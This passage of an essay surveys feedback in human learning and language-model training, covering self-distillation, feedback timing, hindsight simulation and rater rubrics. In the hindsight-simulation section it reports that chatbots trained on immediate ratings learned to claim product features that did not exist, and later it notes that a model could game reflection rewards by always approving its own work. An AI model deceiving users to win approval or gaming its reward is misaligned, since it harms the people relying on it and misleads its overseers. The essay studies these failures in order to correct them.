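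The methods performed about equally on average in the field the model was trained on. In other fields, SDPO left the model worse than before training in four out of five cases. For example, after SDPO training on physics, accuracy at tool use fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, though results varied widely between runs.

### Whether the content of the feedback mattered

The same researchers also analyzed a second method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which puts a reference solution to a mathematics problem in the self-teacher's prompt. The Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, which can be turned on or off, in which they reason at length before answering. The original OPSD setup turned thinking on for the teacher and off for the student, so the teacher differed from the student both in seeing the solution and in using thinking mode.

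Adhinarta and colleagues separately varied whether the teacher used thinking mode and whether it saw the right solution, the solution to another problem, or no solution. They tested the student, Qwen3-8B, on competition mathematics with thinking off. With a thinking teacher, the student's accuracy rose from 19.3% to 33.1% when the teacher saw the right solution, 33.2% when it saw another problem's solution, and 44.6% when it saw none. With a non-thinking teacher, accuracy stayed between 19.1% and 20.4% in all three conditions. The student had learned to reason at length even with thinking off, and the solution had not contributed to the gain. Three other groups reached much the same conclusion in 2026.

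This casts some doubt on the gain from step-aligned critiques reported in the previous section. None of the three versions Kara and Ersoy compared gave the self-teacher an irrelevant critique, so part of the gain they credit to the critique's content may have another source. Song and colleagues' experiment is less open to this problem, because its verdict-only control differed only in the message.

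Adhinarta and colleagues also measured whether a single training step points in a useful direction. If J is the average reward on new problems, g the direction in which a method moves the weights and η a small step size, then

change in J ≈ η × ⟨∇J, g⟩

where ∇J is the direction that raises J fastest. The reward on new problems goes up if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, that is, if their cosine similarity is above zero. With Qwen3-8B on programming, it was +0.121 for GRPO and −0.167 for SDPO. SDPO's direction hardly varied between runs, whereas GRPO's varied a great deal. Detailed feedback did supply the steady signal that its supporters promise, but the signal pointed the wrong way.

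I would not rely too heavily on that measurement. With the Olmo model, SDPO's similarity was slightly positive, at +0.062, but its accuracy on new problems still fell by almost ten points. The researchers took the measurement at the start of training, and much can change in 200 steps.

### How a well-informed teacher removes doubt

One explanation for these losses predates the October results. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues studied what a model writes when it already has the solution. They gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model 100 mathematics problems it usually got wrong, and varied what the prompt included besides the problem. They counted how often the model used ten words that tend to mark uncertainty, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

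| Added to the problem | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The written solution, without the reasoning that led to it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Answers became shorter and more confident as the prompt revealed more of the solution, much as a student's would when copying from an answer key. This becomes a problem when a model without the solution learns to imitate those answers. On the shirt problem, such a model might write "20% of £40 is £8, so £48. Wait, 20% off £48 leaves £38.40", and go on to find the correct answer, £50. The self-teacher has the solution in its prompt and doesn't need to correct itself, so training on its answers makes "Wait" less likely.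 The trained model may then give £48 as its final answer without checking it.

To see whether the style mattered, Kim and colleagues trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either with or without the solution in view. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers and to 20.2% after training on the aided ones. But the aided answers were also about six times shorter, so this comparison can't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of showing less working.

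They then ran SDPO itself on about 14,000 mathematics problems. With the full solution in the self-teacher's prompt, the model's AIME score fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. With the written solution alone, the score still fell, but by less. This is about as close as the model experiments come to varying only specificity, and the less specific guidance lowered the score less.

To test cause more directly, they trained with GRPO but added a penalty for each of the ten words, even in correct answers. Answers became shorter and less accurate, as under SDPO, though the drop was smaller. Penalizing ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would have been a useful comparison, since "check" and "actually" are also used for purposes other than expressing doubt.

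Kim and colleagues attribute SDPO's strong results in Hübotter and colleagues' tests to how narrow those tests were. The chemistry questions came in only six main types, and the programming problems were the ones used in training. Doubt is unnecessary on familiar kinds of problems, where the first approach is usually right. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of training problems, SDPO learned quickly with up to 128 and shortened answers by up to a factor of eight. With 512, GRPO did better even on the training problems. On new competition problems, SDPO made the model worse than it was before training, whatever the size of the training set, and the decline was greater with smaller sets.

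The OPSD results with thinking teachers are an opposite case that also fits this account. The student picked up the habit of reasoning at length and its scores rose, regardless of which solution the teacher had seen.

### Proposed repairs

Most repairs keep the self-teacher but limit its influence. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, start from the idea that the teacher is least trustworthy where it disagrees most with the student, because there its prediction probably depends on having seen the answer. They train the student towards a mixture of the two:

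target ∝ teacher^(1 − α) × student^α

The weight α is zero where the predictions agree and rises with disagreement to at most 0.15. In the earlier example, after "20% of", the student gives "£40" a probability of 0.6 and "the" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.5. With α at its maximum, and all other words treated as one, the target probabilities are about 0.14 and 0.43, still close to the teacher's.

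It seems to be enough to help. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same kind of science questions and tested it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. DemoPSD averaged 54.4%, compared with 46.5% for SDPO. During training, SDPO's chemistry score peaked at 40.5% and then fell to 28.6%. But the GPQA comparison leaves out GRPO, the method that preserved accuracy elsewhere. The researchers also chose a sensitivity setting separately for each field, and at another setting they tried, the gain over SDPO in biology disappeared.

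Other groups use GRPO to determine whether an answer becomes more or less likely, and use the self-teacher only to determine how strongly each token should change. Some apply self-distillation only to the model's failed attempts, or only to problems it cannot solve at all. Adhinarta and colleagues did not test these hybrids, or tasks such as essay writing where no program can mark the answer. Their results count against two particular methods on models of up to 14 billion weights, but don't show that learning from detailed feedback fails in general.

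### How close the match is

These results closely resemble what Goodman and her colleagues found. In both cases, more specific guidance brings faster gains on what the learner practises, but the gains don't carry over to new tasks. Exploration also falls in both cases, if the number of different programs a model writes is a fair measure of it.

Specific feedback is thought to hold human trainees back by steering them away from mistakes. This explanation does not fit SDPO well, because the model writes its whole answer, mistakes included, before it gets any guidance. The harm comes from training it afterwards to imitate the writing of something that already knew the answer. The model in Song and colleagues' work looks closer to the reliance described by the guidance hypothesis, because it got better at using critiques without getting much better at first attempts.

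The damage to the model was also greater. The advantage that trainees gained from specific feedback faded, but no one reports that they became worse at unrelated tasks than before they began. The model that learned physics, however, could no longer use a tool. A model uses the same weights for every task, so a change of style made for one task also affects the others.

For the same reason, the motor-learning remedy of giving plenty of guidance at first and less later may not work here. The Olmo model had already lost nearly six points on new problems by step 80, when SDPO was still well ahead on the problems used in training.

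## When feedback should come

The student who answered £48 could learn of her mistake immediately, at the end of the exercise, or when the teacher returns her book the following week. Researchers have compared such timings for decades without agreeing on which works best. *Learning from Feedback* (Smith and Kimball, 2010) cites a count of 39 studies that tested people some time after they received feedback. Delayed feedback did significantly better in 16, immediate feedback did significantly better in 12, and 11 found no significant difference.

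Kulik and Kulik (1988) had already noticed a pattern in these conflicting results in *Timing of Feedback and Verbal Learning*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies. Immediate feedback usually worked better in studies that used real classroom quizzes and learning materials, while delayed feedback usually worked better in controlled experiments on learning the content of a test. This pattern does not explain why the results conflict, since students' memory works the same way in both settings.

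### Why delay helps in the laboratory

Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007), in *The Effect of Type and Timing of Feedback on Learning*, had students read short passages on general knowledge and take a multiple-choice test. The students saw the correct answers either right after each question or later. On the final test, they supplied the answers from memory. The first experiment had 48 students and the second 40.

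| Treatment of a fact | Correct, with a 10-minute delay and a final test the next day | Correct, with a one-day delay and a final test after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Read but not tested | 31% | 26% |
| Tested, no feedback | 51% | 42% |
| Tested, immediate feedback | 68% | 60% |
| Tested, delayed feedback | 73% | 70% |

The five-point advantage of delay in the first experiment could be due to chance, but the ten-point advantage in the second was statistically significant. In the second experiment, however, delayed feedback came a day closer to the final test, so students had less time to forget it. This probably matters little, because Smith and Kimball varied the gap between feedback and final test from five to seven days and found that it made almost no difference.

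Psychologists have two main explanations for the benefit of delay. One is the spacing effect, which means that people remember something better if they see it twice with a gap in between than twice in a row. A student who answers correctly and sees the answer a day later benefits from that gap. The other explanation, which Kulhavy and Anderson proposed in 1972, is that a fresh mistake interferes with learning the right answer, and a delay gives the student time to forget the mistake.

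If delayed feedback helps by spacing out study, it should mainly protect answers that were right the first time, whereas if it helps by letting people forget their errors, it should mainly improve answers that were wrong. Smith and Kimball tested this with trivia questions, giving feedback either immediately or about eight minutes later. A week afterwards, the delay raised the chance of repeating a correct answer by 15 percentage points but had no consistent effect on whether people corrected their errors. Delay did help with initially wrong answers in the second experiment by Butler and colleagues, so forgetting errors may play some part, but the evidence for spacing is stronger.

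If spacing is the cause, the feedback doesn't have to be delayed. When Smith and Kimball had people study each fact once more, about eight minutes after the feedback, immediate and delayed feedback worked equally well. A teacher could correct the shirt problem at once and return to it later. In the spacing research they summarise, the best gap is roughly 5% to 20% of the time until the test. For an exam in 30 days, that is between a day and a half and six days.

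Spacing may also help less with the shirt problem than with trivia. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) describe a review of 120 articles in which spacing helped in over 80% of studies of verbal learning and of motor skills. Among studies of intellectual skills such as calculation, only a third found a benefit and half found no effect.

### Why classrooms give different answers

Butler and colleagues made their students look at each piece of feedback for ten seconds, but a student who gets a marked test back a week later can glance at the grade and put it away. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a 2023 review, gives this lack of attention as a common explanation for the advantage of immediate feedback in classrooms, where students may have moved on to other things by the time late feedback arrives.

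Some classroom comparisons also changed more than the timing. In *Provision of Feedback During Preparation For Academic Testing*, Dihoff and colleagues (2004) found that immediate feedback during exam preparation worked better than feedback given at the end of the practice test or a day later. The immediate feedback came from a card on which students scratched off answers until they found the right one. Butler and colleagues point out that the card also makes students process the feedback on every question.

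When feedback is delayed, students practising a method may also repeat a mistake many times before anyone corrects it. A student with ten discount problems for homework could add 20% of the sale price ten times. Shute describes an experiment by Corbett and Anderson with a computer tutor for programming. One version stopped students at each error and made them fix it, while others let them choose when to correct errors or ask for feedback. The students who were stopped at each error finished fastest, but all the groups with feedback did equally well on later tests.

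The best timing may also depend on the task and the student. Shute reports evidence that immediate feedback suits hard tasks and weaker students, while delayed feedback suits easy tasks and stronger students. For example, a student who has no idea how to undo a discount gains little from waiting a week for feedback. But according to *Let Me Teach You*, Hattie and Timperley hold that complex tasks benefit from delay because learners need time to process them. Task difficulty could plausibly explain the conflicting results, but it doesn't provide a dependable rule for timing feedback.

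The largest experiment, *ManyClasses 1* (Fyfe and colleagues, 2021), found no general effect of timing. It compared immediate feedback on assignments with feedback a few days later, randomising within each of 38 college classes. The sample was more than 2,000 students at five universities, according to Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021). The estimated effect on later class assessments was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. None of 40 characteristics of classes and students, all chosen in advance, clearly changed the effect. Delay may have helped modestly in some kinds of class, but the study included few of them.

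Smith and Kimball's result suggests one possible reason for the null finding. Students who revise for an exam see the material again regardless of when they got feedback, which could remove the advantage of delay. But revision does not always remove it. Learning and the Brain's *Sooner or Later* describes an experiment by Hillary Mullet's team in which college students got feedback on mathematical assignments either on submission or a week later. The students who got delayed feedback did better on the related exam questions, although students strongly preferred immediate feedback. The Learning Scientists, describing what appears to be the same experiment, put the difference at about 8%.

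The 2023 meta-analysis by Cai and colleagues also found a higher average effect for delayed feedback (g = 0.56) than for immediate feedback (g = 0.41). But the average for delayed feedback comes from only 7 studies, compared with 38 for immediate feedback, and Clearing House Unterricht does not list timing among the features that significantly affected the results. In second-language teaching, however, *Optimal timing of treatment for errors in second language learning* (2023), a review, found immediate correction at least as good as delayed correction.

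A teacher who can return work today or on Thursday therefore has little reason to worry about which day to choose. It probably matters more whether students read the feedback and see the material again.

### Judging after the consequences

Feedback in model training can be delayed at two points. Raters may judge a response some time after the model produces it, and what they know may have changed by then. The judgement may also no longer apply to the model if the weight update comes much later.

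Raters usually judge a response as soon as they have read it, so they must guess how good its consequences will be. The response itself can distort that guess. A shopper who asks for an 8K television will be pleased to hear that one is in stock, and will be disappointed only when the television arrives and isn't 8K.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem in a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot had the full list of features, but the customer had to ask about them. A large model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated what happened after the decision, and compared pairs of conversations to supply the training preferences. In ordinary training, it judged each conversation straight away. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it was given the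 simulated outcome before judging, such as whether the television had 8K resolution.

The researchers then measured what customers actually gained. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,600 when the cheapest suitable option cost $1,000 scored 0.625. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, trained on 10,000 comparisons. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an older method related to GRPO that trains on new responses scored by a reward model, while DPO trains directly on the recorded pairs.

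| Training method | What the judge saw | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Real benefit to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Conversation and simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Conversation and simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Chatbots trained on immediate judgements satisfied nearly everyone but left the average customer worse off than if they had bought nothing. The chatbots learned to claim features that the products did not have.

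People reacted much as the simulated customers had. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants for ten shopping scenarios and split them evenly between two versions of a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers then chose whether to keep it.

| Chatbot's training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Real benefit | Regret rate |
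|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgement | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgement after simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome are almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The ratings after the outcome differ greatly. However, ten scenarios are a small sample of shopping decisions, and participants chose from set questions and read answers the chatbots had generated in advance.

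The simulator does not have to be very accurate for the method to help. Even when the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes, PPO training produced a real benefit of 0.12. The chatbot can raise a rater's hopes by what it says, but it cannot alter a simulated outcome if the simulator never sees the conversation. It might still benefit from the simulator's mistakes by luck, but not by being more persuasive.

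RLHS changes the evidence the rater sees more than the timing of the feedback. The rater learns nothing from the wait, and a rater with the product list could have caught the false claim about 8K resolution immediately. Hindsight has a clearer advantage when nobody can check the answer at the time, as with advice about a career or a medical treatment. But those outcomes would also be the hardest for a model to simulate.

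**How far ahead to look.** Liang and colleagues also worked out how much a judge loses by seeing only the first N steps of what follows. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at any step lies between r_min and r_max. The measured difference in value between two policies is then wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total value can be at most 10. Stopping after 10 steps could leave an error of up to 3.1, but stopping after 50 leaves at most 0.05.

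Taking a longer view also makes it harder to tell which decision caused a failure, and this formula leaves that out. If an agent spends a day building a website and the site then fails, the failure is good evidence that something went wrong, but any of hundreds of decisions could be responsible. Judging each step would locate the mistake sooner, but the rater would again have to guess the consequences. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple simulation may not capture tasks with many stages, and suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold.

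### Judgements about an earlier model

Developers may use a rater's judgement of a response weeks after it was made, or use it repeatedly while the policy changes. The policy being trained then differs from the one that produced the response.

Suppose the policy answers the shirt problem with £50 in 60% of cases and £48 in 30%. Raters who see two independent responses will choose between £50 and £48 in 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 36% of pairs. After some training, the policy might answer £50 in 95% of cases and £48 in 2%, so that choice would appear in fewer than 4% of new pairs. The old labels mostly correct a mistake that the policy has nearly stopped making. The policy may also have developed a new fault that no rater has commented on, such as telling users to divide by 0.8 whatever the discount.

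The formula for DPO shows how an old pair loses its influence. Training pushes on a pair in proportion to

sigmoid(−m), where m = β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

Here π is the probability the policy now gives a response, and π_ref is the probability the reference policy gave it. The margin m starts at 0, so the push starts at 0.5. When the policy has learned the pair well enough for m to reach 3, the push has fallen to about 0.05. That is sensible if the policy has learned what it needed from the pair, but the remaining data may contain nothing about the policy's current faults.

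Offline training, including most uses of DPO, relies on a fixed set of responses, while in online training the current policy generates new ones. People do not necessarily judge these new responses. In Liang and colleagues' PPO runs, they were scored by a reward model trained on comparisons collected beforehand. Online training of this kind still relies on old human judgements, and the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores responses unlike those in its training data.

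In the simulated shop, immediate judgement left customers significantly worse off under PPO (−0.71) than under DPO (−0.51). PPO also produced a wider gap between satisfaction and real benefit than SimPO, another offline method. A likely reason is that a policy generating its own responses can keep finding better ways to please a misguided judge, whereas an offline policy learns only from the examples it was given. When the judge saw the outcomes, PPO and DPO both reached 0.18.

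The comparison suggests that developers should fix what raters can see before they make training more responsive to raters' choices. It doesn't show that offline training is better in general, because PPO and DPO differ in more than how fresh their responses are, and the comparison used one small model in one artificial shop. Collecting new judgements during training would address stale feedback more directly, but raters would have to keep working throughout.

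### Asking the model to reflect first

*Let Me Teach You* proposes another kind of delay. Before giving any feedback, the developer asks the model to look for errors in its own answer. The feedback then covers both the answer and the reflection. When Borges and her co-authors suggested this in 2024, they knew of nobody who had tried it.

Suppose the model answers £48 to the shirt problem and then writes, "I have checked this and it is correct." If the rater marks the answer wrong, the developer also learns that the check failed, and so gets two training examples from one judgement. If the model instead writes, "I think I took 20% of the wrong price", the same verdict shows that the model was right to doubt its answer, but the rater must make a further judgement to confirm that it found the right mistake.

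The proposal resembles the motor-learning experiment in which people who guessed their error before hearing it stayed accurate after the feedback stopped. Song and colleagues' success with feedback modelling is also encouraging, but it does not test the proposal, because their model learned to predict a critic's comments and was not judged on its own reflections.

Training could also go wrong if raters reward reflections that sound careful, because the policy may learn to express doubt about everything, including £50. Rewarding reflections that match the verdict would be safer, but a model that is nearly always right could still get most of the reward by always approving its own work.

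### What a wait does to a student but not to a model

Most explanations for why the timing of classroom feedback matters depend on changes in the student while she waits. She forgets her mistake, or her memory of the right answer weakens enough for a second look to be useful. A model's weights don't change between updates. If developers store a comparison for a month and then apply it to the same weights, the update will be the same as on the first day. The wait matters only if other training happens in the meantime, so the number and content of the intervening updates measure delay better than elapsed time does.

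Uncorrected practice also affects students and models differently. A student who uses the wrong method ten times may find it harder to give up. Producing an answer does not change a model's weights, so a model can answer £48 ten thousand times without becoming more likely to do so, unless developers later train on those answers. Within a single conversation, however, an early mistake can make later answers worse, because it stays in the prompt and the model may build on it.

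Perhaps the best explanation for why delayed feedback fails in classrooms is that students ignore it once they have lost interest in the task. This problem doesn't apply to models, but it can affect raters. A rater who returns to a conversation a week later to judge its consequences may also have forgotten what the model said, so developers who collect delayed judgements need to show the rater the original response alongside the outcome.

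## Instructions, rubrics and comparison tasks for raters

A rater who compares two responses does much the same job as a teacher who marks essays, and researchers have known for over a century how widely markers disagree. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of two English examination papers to well over a hundred American high schools and asked teachers to mark them. One paper received marks from about 50 out of 100 to the high 90s. Because marking English might be a matter of taste, they repeated this with a geometry paper, and those marks ran from 28 to the 90s. Some teachers had taken marks off for untidy work, and others had marked only the mathematics.

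### Why markers disagree

Suppose a student answers the shirt problem by writing only "£50". One marker gives full marks for the right answer, and another takes off half the marks because the student showed no method. Each might give the same mark again next week, so they disagree because they are measuring different things, not because either is careless. Markers also differ in severity, and a single marker may become harsher or more lenient while marking a long pile of scripts.

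In 1920, Thorndike found that when army officers rated their men separately on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, each man's ratings agreed too closely to be believable. A good general impression had raised all of them, an effect he called a halo. It also affects marking, as when neat handwriting earns an essay a better mark for argument. Adding more criteria to a mark sheet doesn't help much if one impression determines the score on each.

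Averaging several markers reduces some of these errors. If any two markers' scores correlate at r, the average of k markers has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the scores of any two markers correlate at r = 0.5, the reliability of the average score is 0.67 with two markers and 0.8 with four. But reliability only means that another group of similar markers would produce similar scores. If all the markers are impressed by neat handwriting, adding more of them will make the marks more stable without reducing that bias.

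### What rubrics, examples and training change

A rubric lists the criteria for a piece of work and usually describes each level of quality. In *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007), Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies and found that markers with a rubric typically gave exactly the same score in 55% to 75% of cases. They concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially rubrics that have a separate score for each criterion, are specific to the topic, and come with examples or training for markers.

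They also concluded that using a rubric does not by itself ensure that marks are valid, that is, that they measure what they should. If a rubric for the shirt problem gave most of its marks for clear working, markers could all agree that a neatly explained £48 deserves a high score.

Later reviews broadly support the finding on reliability. *A review of rubric use in higher education* reports that rubrics tend to help markers interpret students' work in a relatively similar way, but calls for more rigorous research. *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) notes that both the evidence for rubrics and the criticism of them have grown.

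Analytic rubrics score each criterion separately, while holistic rubrics give one overall score. According to a guide by the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020), analytic rubrics are often more accurate for judging an individual student. Holistic rubrics are thought to be easier and cheaper for large assessments that only need results for a whole population. Preference-based training is closer to these large assessments, because the reward model learns from thousands of judgements together. By the same reasoning, separate criteria should matter more when a rater writes a critique of one output.

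Markers can interpret words such as "excellent" and "partly correct" differently, so examination boards also use anchor examples. Senior examiners agree on the marks for a sample of real scripts, and other markers practise on those scripts until their marks match. Supervisors may later mix pre-marked scripts in with the others to identify markers whose standards have drifted. Since boards usually introduce the rubric, the examples and the training together, it is hard to say how much each contributes.

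### Comparative judgement

Comparative judgement avoids mark schemes almost entirely. Judges decide which of two pieces of work is better, and a statistical model turns many such decisions into a score for each piece. *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement to assess student work* explains that a severe judge and a lenient judge can make the same choice between two essays, so differences in severity do not affect the scores.

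The method comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published his law of comparative judgement in 1927. He assumed that the impression an object makes on a judge varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around a typical value. Two essays of similar quality will therefore sometimes change places. In the simplest version, where all the curves have the same spread σ and the impressions are independent,

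P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (σ√2))

where μ is an essay's typical value and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If A's typical value is one σ above B's, A will win about 76% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models replaces the bell curve with the very similar sigmoid.

*Sleep supports the consolidation of newly learned statistical concepts* applies the method to participants' explanations of a p-value, a measure used in statistical tests. Ten markers with psychology doctorates each judged 118 pairs of explanations, and each explanation appeared 20 times across all markers.

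That is also about the number of appearances that recent evidence recommends. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed the decisions from 101 judging sessions. They measured reliability mainly with a statistic called scale separation reliability:

(variance of the scores − average squared error of the scores) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and an average squared error of 0.8, the reliability is 0.8. Kinnear and his co-authors recommend aiming for a reliability of at least 0.8. When they randomly split each session's judges into two groups, the two groups' scores nearly always correlated above 0.7 if one group's reliability was above 0.8.

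Their analysis suggests that ten decisions per piece of work will usually be enough. A class set of 30 essays then needs 300 decisions, and each essay appears 20 times because each decision involves two pieces. An earlier meta-analysis of 49 assessments, by Verhavert and colleagues (2019), counted appearances instead and found that 10 to 14 per piece gave a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 gave 0.90.

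Adaptive pairing seemed to reduce the number of comparisons needed. In 2012, Alastair Pollitt, who promoted comparative judgement in schools, described a system that used earlier results to choose the next pairs, so that judges would not waste time on obvious mismatches. Later work showed that such algorithms inflate the reliability statistic. Among sessions with similar numbers of comparisons, Kinnear and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it.

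In comparative judgement, judges produce reliable scores without a rubric, but much of that reliability comes from comparing each piece many times, so it doesn't show that criteria are unnecessary. In preference data, a response often appears in only one pair, and nobody compares answers to different prompts. The reward model therefore has to rely on patterns across many prompts, which makes any bias that raters share especially important.

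Comparative judgement, like preference-based training, ranks work without showing how to improve it. A student who is told only that her explanation came 40th out of 118 doesn't know what was wrong with it. *A Collaboratively-Derived Research Agenda for E-assessment in Undergraduate Mathematics* lists as an open question how the method could support learning.

### What developers ask raters to do

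OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for much later work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who passed a screening test, received training and detailed written instructions, and could ask questions in a shared chat room. They ranked four to nine responses to each prompt.

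The priorities in those instructions changed during the project, as if students had prepared under one mark scheme and sat the exam under another. While collecting training data, OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what it really cared about.

The team also dropped a vague question, whether a response was "potentially harmful", because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

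*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a newer set of instructions that is much closer to a school rubric. These guidelines were written for a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons made by over 6,400 people. Raters first score each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, with a description of every level. They also tick boxes for particular faults, such as missing information. Then they say which response is better and by how much, and justify the choice in a sentence or two. They may use a search engine but not AI tools.

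The guidelines put overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness and then clarity. Length and complexity should normally decide only between responses that are otherwise equal. An example about the 2024 European football championship shows how to weigh mistakes. One response gives the right winner but the wrong date and city, while the other gives the wrong winner. The first is better despite having more errors, because the user asked who won.

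Two details are less convincing. First, raters can say that neither response is valid, but they cannot record a tie between two good ones. The guidelines tell them to slightly prefer the shorter response in that case, so the data shows a preference for brevity where raters had no preference. Second, length should rarely matter under the guidelines, but 31% of the written justifications contain words related to it. Some of those words, such as "detailed", may refer to useful content, but the figure suggests that raters pay more attention to length than they are supposed to.

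In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), crowdworkers earned one cent per comparison and were asked to apply a "preference vector" of (0.7071, 0.7071), which means giving equal weight to helpfulness and verbosity. The instructions defined both criteria, but at that rate of pay workers had little reason to work out what the vector added.

### What agreement figures measure

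Raw percentages can make agreement look better than it is, since two people choosing at random between two options will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement of 50%, an observed 72.6% gives a kappa of about 0.45. Weighted versions also penalise large disagreements more than small ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated weighted kappa for two datasets before anyone had removed the disagreements. The table compares these figures with others, including two from *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data in several languages, and *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), which had three trained people label 3,000 responses as safe or unsafe.

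| Judgements | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, raters who supplied training data | Same preference | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, separate raters who took no screening test | Same preference | 77.3% |
| *TaP* | Same preference | Nearly 80% |
| *SimpleSafetyTests* | All three gave the same label | 92% |
| MultiPref, unfiltered | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | Weighted kappa | 0.39 |
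| HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | Weighted kappa | 0.89 |

The high kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference depends partly on what its developers removed. They collected three to five judgements of each pair, kept the three that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3, where negative numbers favour the first response. The dataset keeps −2, −2 and −1, which look nearly unanimous. The kappa therefore shows that the remaining labels are consistent, but not that a new rater would usually agree with them.

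The safety labels come closest to showing what careful instructions can achieve. The researchers revised their guidelines over several rounds to settle difficult cases, and told raters to apply them instead of their own beliefs. But judging whether a response is unsafe is probably easier than choosing between two acceptable answers, and no comparison group did the same task with vaguer instructions.

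High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, more often than people did. The models may have judged better, or they may have shared the same biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that mood, attention and working conditions affect what human raters reward, and that people working under the same conditions may make correlated errors. If the errors of five equally accurate raters correlated at 0.5, their average would be about as precise as that of 1.7 independent raters. The proposal is still a hypothesis, but developers could test it by having raters repeat some comparisons at different points in a shift.

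### Ratings and rankings

Whether raters score responses or choose between them may affect which response they prefer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for single responses and direct choices between pairs. When they converted the scores into preferences, these matched the direct choices for only about 41% of the 500 pairs judged by people.

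The two methods favoured opposite responses in only 14% of pairs, about a third of the pairs where both gave a clear preference. In another 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a preference.

Raters also disagreed with each other when they used the same method. When Bansal and his co-authors compared one rater's choices with the majority choice of three others, counting a tie against a preference as half a match, agreement was 62.7%. By the same rule, agreement between ratings and rankings is about 63%. Much of the apparent difference between methods may therefore be ordinary disagreement about responses of similar quality.

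A later step gives some evidence that the method of collecting feedback itself matters. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model. When they picked the better response, the ranking-based model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-based model by 5.3. When they scored the responses instead, the improvements were almost equal, at 4.3 points for the ranking-based model and 5.0 for the ratings-based model. A developer who uses the same format to collect feedback and to evaluate the model may therefore overestimate the benefit of training.

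### How confident wording hides errors

A vague question about quality also lets raters overlook mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers give responses an overall score and another group mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although a false statement can harm a user more than a refusal.

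Asking about errors separately did not remove the problem, because of something much like a halo effect. As an attention check, Hosking and his co-authors included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that raters formed a bad first impression and then expected to find other faults.

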